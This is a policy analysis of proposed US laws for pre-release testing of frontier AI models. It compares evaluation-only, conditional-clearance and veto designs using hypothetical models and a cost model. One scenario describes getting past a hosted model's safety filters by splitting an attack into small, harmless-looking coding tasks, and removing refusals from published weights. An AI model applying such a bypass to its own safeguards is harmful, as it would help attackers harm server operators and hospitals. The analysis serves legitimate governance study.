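The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill numbered S. 2938, would require testing but would not create a veto over release. It would forbid a developer to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rule. The developer would have to hand over what the Energy Secretary requests, and the department would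 test the model and give the developer a formal report. Nothing in the bill makes release depend on passing the tests, so a developer could release a model the day after learning from the report that it can disable a power grid.

The bill could still hold up a release in practice. It sets no time limit on the department's requests, and a developer that deploys before answering one breaks the law. An Energy Secretary who wanted to stop a model could keep asking for more material. The bill also directs the department to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days, so Congress could add a real veto later.

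The bill that failed to pass the Senate on 29 September 2026 was Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The objection ended that attempt but did not defeat the bill. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing, though he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. The previous week, *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he planned to seek passage of a bill requiring safety tests before new models come out, apparently the same one.

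Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. In July Warner had proposed the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, which his office (2026) described as creating a mandatory secure testing environment. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay a penalty of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). If courts imposed only that minimum, a leading developer could treat it as a business expense. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act also failed to get unanimous consent in mid-September.

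A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing that month came closer to a true veto. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

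### A hosted model with a gap in its filters

Suppose a large American developer called Calder has trained a model called Heron, which can find unknown flaws in widely used email servers and write working attacks on them. Calder plans to sell access over the internet, with filters that block requests to do either. Nobody has noticed that users can get past the filters by splitting an attack into small coding tasks that each look harmless.

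Training Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so every proposal with a compute threshold covers it. If training had taken 9 × 10²⁵, neither the FRONTIER Act nor S. 2938 would have covered the model, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework would still have covered the model, because its threshold is 10²⁵.

Calder submits a near-final version of Heron on day 0 and has told customers to expect the model on day 30. To isolate the effect of the reviewer's powers, we assume that the testers are equally good in every design, have 30 days, and find the weakness on day 12. Until then, only Calder and the testers have the model. Calder's engineers need until day 34 to build a better filter.

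| Day | Evaluation without a veto | Conditional clearance | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | CAISI tells Calder and recommends a repair | The agency tells Calder and asks an outside validator to repeat the attack | The evaluator tells Calder and the agency |
| 30 | Everyone gets Heron, weakness included | Approved defenders get Heron | Nobody gets Heron |
| 34 | Calder installs a repair that leaves a gap | Calder submits the same repair for testing | Calder submits the same repair for testing |
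| 44 | The public version still has the gap | The public gets Heron with the gap closed | The second review continues |
| 60 | The public version still has the gap | No change | The public gets Heron with the gap closed |

Under OpenAI's design, Calder itself decides on day 30 whether to release the model. A rival is about to release a similar one, so Calder goes ahead. It publishes CAISI's finding without the method, so both customers and attackers learn that a weakness exists. Four days later it installs a filter that blocks the exact method CAISI used but misses a simple variation. OpenAI's blueprint leaves Congress to decide which changes need a new evaluation, and a tighter filter probably wouldn't need one. Without one, the variation goes undetected until a researcher or a criminal finds it.

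A more careful company would have waited, and Calder might have too if it feared lawsuits, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. The worst case under this design is a late review. If a backlog had kept CAISI from starting before day 25, Heron would have gone on sale without anyone knowing about the weakness.

Adding section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on day 30 if the attacks could shut down enough hospitals to reach the bill's threshold. Calder could apply for a hearing on day 31 and would get a decision by day 61. The order would lapse by day 68 unless the Secretary had made it final. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, so Calder could end it sooner by repairing the filter. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. But if Heron only helped thieves read company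 email, the harm would probably fall below the threshold and Calder could keep selling it.

Under Rasser's design, Calder and the agency would argue about which row of Rasser's table applies. Calder would call the weakness a narrow bypass, which calls for a patch and monitoring. The agency would call it a high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass, which justifies restricting access. Anthropic and the government had much the same argument in June. Under this design, though, the validator has until day 30 to repeat the attack, the agency must give written reasons, and Calder can take the agency to court.

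If the validator agrees with the agency, email software companies and hospital networks get Heron on day 30 and can start patching. The agency tests Calder's repair, finds the gap on day 36 and confirms a second repair by day 44, so ordinary customers wait two weeks longer. The plan fails if the agency misses the day 30 deadline, because it then has no valid restriction and Heron goes to everyone, as it would under OpenAI's design.

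With a veto, the agency can refuse the release on day 30 if the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the filters. A plain refusal covers every customer, so the defenders get no access either. The example assumes that Calder then has to go through a second full review, which ends on day 60. An agency with a veto that could also retest a repair in ten days and give defenders early access would do as well as Rasser's, so the extra delay comes from the procedure and not from the power to refuse.

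Anthropic's optional limits would change who can stop Heron. If the agency could rely only on outside findings, its own experts might discover the gap on day 20, but the agency couldn't block Heron if the outside evaluator considered the problem minor. If the agency had to sue, a judge would decide, and Calder could sell Heron during the case unless the law allowed a temporary block.

### The same model with published weights

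Now suppose Calder plans to publish Heron's weights on day 30, which would let users run it without the filters. The testers also remove Heron's refusals and find that it will attack email servers for anyone who asks.

Under OpenAI's design, CAISI can warn Calder and the companies that make the servers, but Calder can publish anyway. A later lawsuit might compensate a hospital but would not remove the copies. Khan points out that the blueprint's reporting duties also fit open models badly, because a developer cannot observe incidents on other people's computers.

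The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would work if the Secretary issued it before day 30. The order would cover altered versions of Heron and later models trained in substantial part on its answers. After publication, it would still bind Calder and anyone who knowingly acted together with Calder, but not a stranger who had downloaded the file.

Most of Rasser's conditions would stop working once the weights were published, but his proposed agency could withhold the weights and let approved defenders use a hosted version. The danger is his rule that restrictions lapse when officials miss a deadline. Officials can correct that mistake for a hosted model with a new order, but a single late decision about weights would allow a release that they couldn't reverse.

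The veto fits this case best. The agency refuses on day 30, which protects the public until somebody steals Heron or publishes a model that matches it. Amodei's suggestion that the government could also reverse a release would not help here. S. 2938 expressly covers open-source releases, but Calder could comply by handing over Heron's weights for testing and then publish them whatever the tests found.

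### A harmless model that fails the test

Calder also submits Wren, a hosted model for writing accounting software. On day 12 the testers wrongly report that Wren can break into servers. Somebody had turned off a standard protection on their practice server, and the attack would fail on a real one.

Under OpenAI's design, Wren goes on sale on day 30 with an official warning attached. Calder publishes a rebuttal, and some banks decide not to buy until the argument is over. The error costs Calder sales, but anyone who wants Wren can still buy it.

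Rasser's validator is the best protection against this kind of mistake. If the validator repeats the attack on a properly configured server, the new test disproves the finding and Wren is released on time. If the validator uses the faulty server, Wren's users face the same two-week restriction as Heron's.

With a veto and no second tester, the agency blocks Wren on day 30, and the error may go unnoticed until the second review. Anthropic's framework offers some help by suggesting a fast appeal to a judge and equal treatment of models with equal abilities, so Calder could point to a similar accounting model already on sale. If the agency had to sue before blocking a model, its lawyers would need to defend the test in court, and Calder's experts would probably ask how the testers had set up the server.

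### What each design costs

A simple model can show when each design comes out ahead. It uses these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a submitted model has a serious flaw.
- *d* is the chance that the review finds the flaw.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, or the chance that the review wrongly flags a safe model.
- *a* is the chance that somebody acts on the finding and prevents the harm.
- *H* is the harm if a flawed model reaches the public without a repair.
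- *L* is the cost of the delay when somebody acts.

The chance that the review flags a model, rightly or wrongly, is:

q = pd + (1 − p)f

The expected cost per model is the harm that the review fails to prevent plus the delay it causes. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 mark the values of *a* and *L* that belong to each design:

Evaluation without a veto = p(1 − da₁)H + a₁qL₁

Conditional clearance = p(1 − da₂)H + a₂qL₂

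Veto = p(1 − da₃)H + a₃qL₃

The formulas leave out the burden of the 30-day review, which is the same in every design. They also assume that people act on false alarms as often as on true ones, since nobody can tell them apart at the time.

All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw, the review finds 80% of flaws and flags 10% of safe models, and an unrepaired flaw does $5 billion of harm. Then q, the chance that the review flags a model, is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%. Suppose also that keeping a model from everyone costs its developer and users $20 million a day, so a 30-day block costs $600 million. Two weeks of restricted release cost $200 million, which is less per day because approved users have the model. A developer that voluntarily heeds a warning bears the same cost as under restricted release.

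| | Evaluation without a veto | Conditional clearance | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody acts (*a*) | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Cost of delay when they do (*L*) | $200 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Expected harm | $150 million | $70 million | $60 million |
| Expected cost of delay | $13.5 million | $24.3 million | $77.0 million |
| Total per model | $163.5 million | $94.3 million | $137.0 million |

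Conditional clearance is cheapest on these numbers because it prevents nearly as much harm as the veto with a third of the delay. Without review, the expected harm would be $250 million per model.

The ranking depends on the numbers, so the next table varies them one at a time to show when each stronger power does better than evaluation alone.

| Number changed | Starting value | Conditional clearance does better | Veto does better |
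|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a flaw (*H*) | $5 billion | Above $675 million | Above $3.5 billion |
| Chance of a flaw (*p*) | 5% | Above 0.5% | Above 3.2% |
| Chance the review finds it (*d*) | 80% | Above 8% | Above 50% |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 10% | At any rate | Below 16% |
| Chance the developer acts voluntarily (*a₁*) | 50% | Below 90% | Below 65% |

The case for conditions depends much less on test accuracy and developers' behavior than the case for a veto does. A veto justifies its longer delays only if tests are fairly accurate, and it loses its advantage over evaluation alone if developers already act on two warnings out of three. Developers may well act less often than that, because they bear much of the cost of a delay while other people bear most of the harm from an attack. Legal liability would make developers pay for more of that harm, provided victims could trace it to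 the model.

A veto would beat conditional clearance on hosted models only if the harm exceeded about $26 billion or the agency cut the delay after a refusal from 30 days to about 13.

The order reverses if the developer publishes the model's weights. If the harm rises to $20 billion and conditions prevent it only half the time, conditional clearance costs about $614 million per model and the veto costs about $317 million. Conditional clearance is then no better than evaluation alone with the same harm. The veto would remain cheaper than conditions until each block cost about $2.9 billion, or nearly five months at $20 million a day.

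These totals count deaths and lost sales in the same currency, which many people will reject. A legislator who gives extra weight to deaths can raise *H* and see whether the ranking changes.

### Would mandatory vetting make anyone safer?

Sexton argues that a model that fails review should not reach the public, and criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Castro argues that compulsory approval would slow American companies and politicise their releases while doing little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. The formulas help show where they disagree.

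They disagree partly about how much harm a review can prevent when attackers can turn to foreign models instead. In the example, the veto would do worse than evaluation alone once such models accounted for just over 30% or so of the $5 billion in harm. Conditional clearance would keep its advantage until the share reached about 86%. Castro's objection is therefore a strong one against a broad veto but much weaker against a short period of restricted access.

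Castro's point about time is stronger than it first appears. He notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, which is awkward for Amodei's comparison. Nobody proposes reviews that long for AI, but even a short routine delay is expensive because it applies to every model, including the great majority that are safe. At $20 million a day, making every developer wait two more days would erase the veto's advantage over evaluation alone, and four more days would erase the advantage of conditional clearance.

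Rasser answers that official tests would overlap with the developer's own, which is true if developers submit models early and the agency has enough testers. If developers have to finish their own tests first, Castro is right about the delay, and an agency as small as today's CAISI would make it longer. Rasser also argues that a company can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown like the one in June.

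Each of them fears an official who rewards friends and punishes critics. Castro asks how Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up all its new models. He wrote in May, before the government held up two of them without a licensing law. Sexton replies that the White House already has a standing veto in practice, and that officials treated Fable 5 far more harshly than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar. The events of June support Sexton, but a new law would improve matters only if it also stopped the government from blocking models outside that law. The FRONTIER Act attempts this by making its emergency power exclusive. Without such a clause, a developer could pass a mandatory review and still receive an export letter the following week.

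Sexton and Rasser differ less in their practical recommendations than in their conclusions. Both want more money for CAISI. Sexton wants trusted defenders to get models first, and he wants decisions to expire and be reversible where possible. For a hosted model, this resembles Rasser's ladder more than a flat refusal. Sexton also concedes that government agencies can be slow.

Castro would put most of the effort into repairing insecure software, since attackers already exploit old flaws without advanced AI. Better security would lower *H* in every design and protect people against foreign models that no American reviewer can block. But replacing a hospital's old systems takes years, and Calder wants to release Heron in 30 days.
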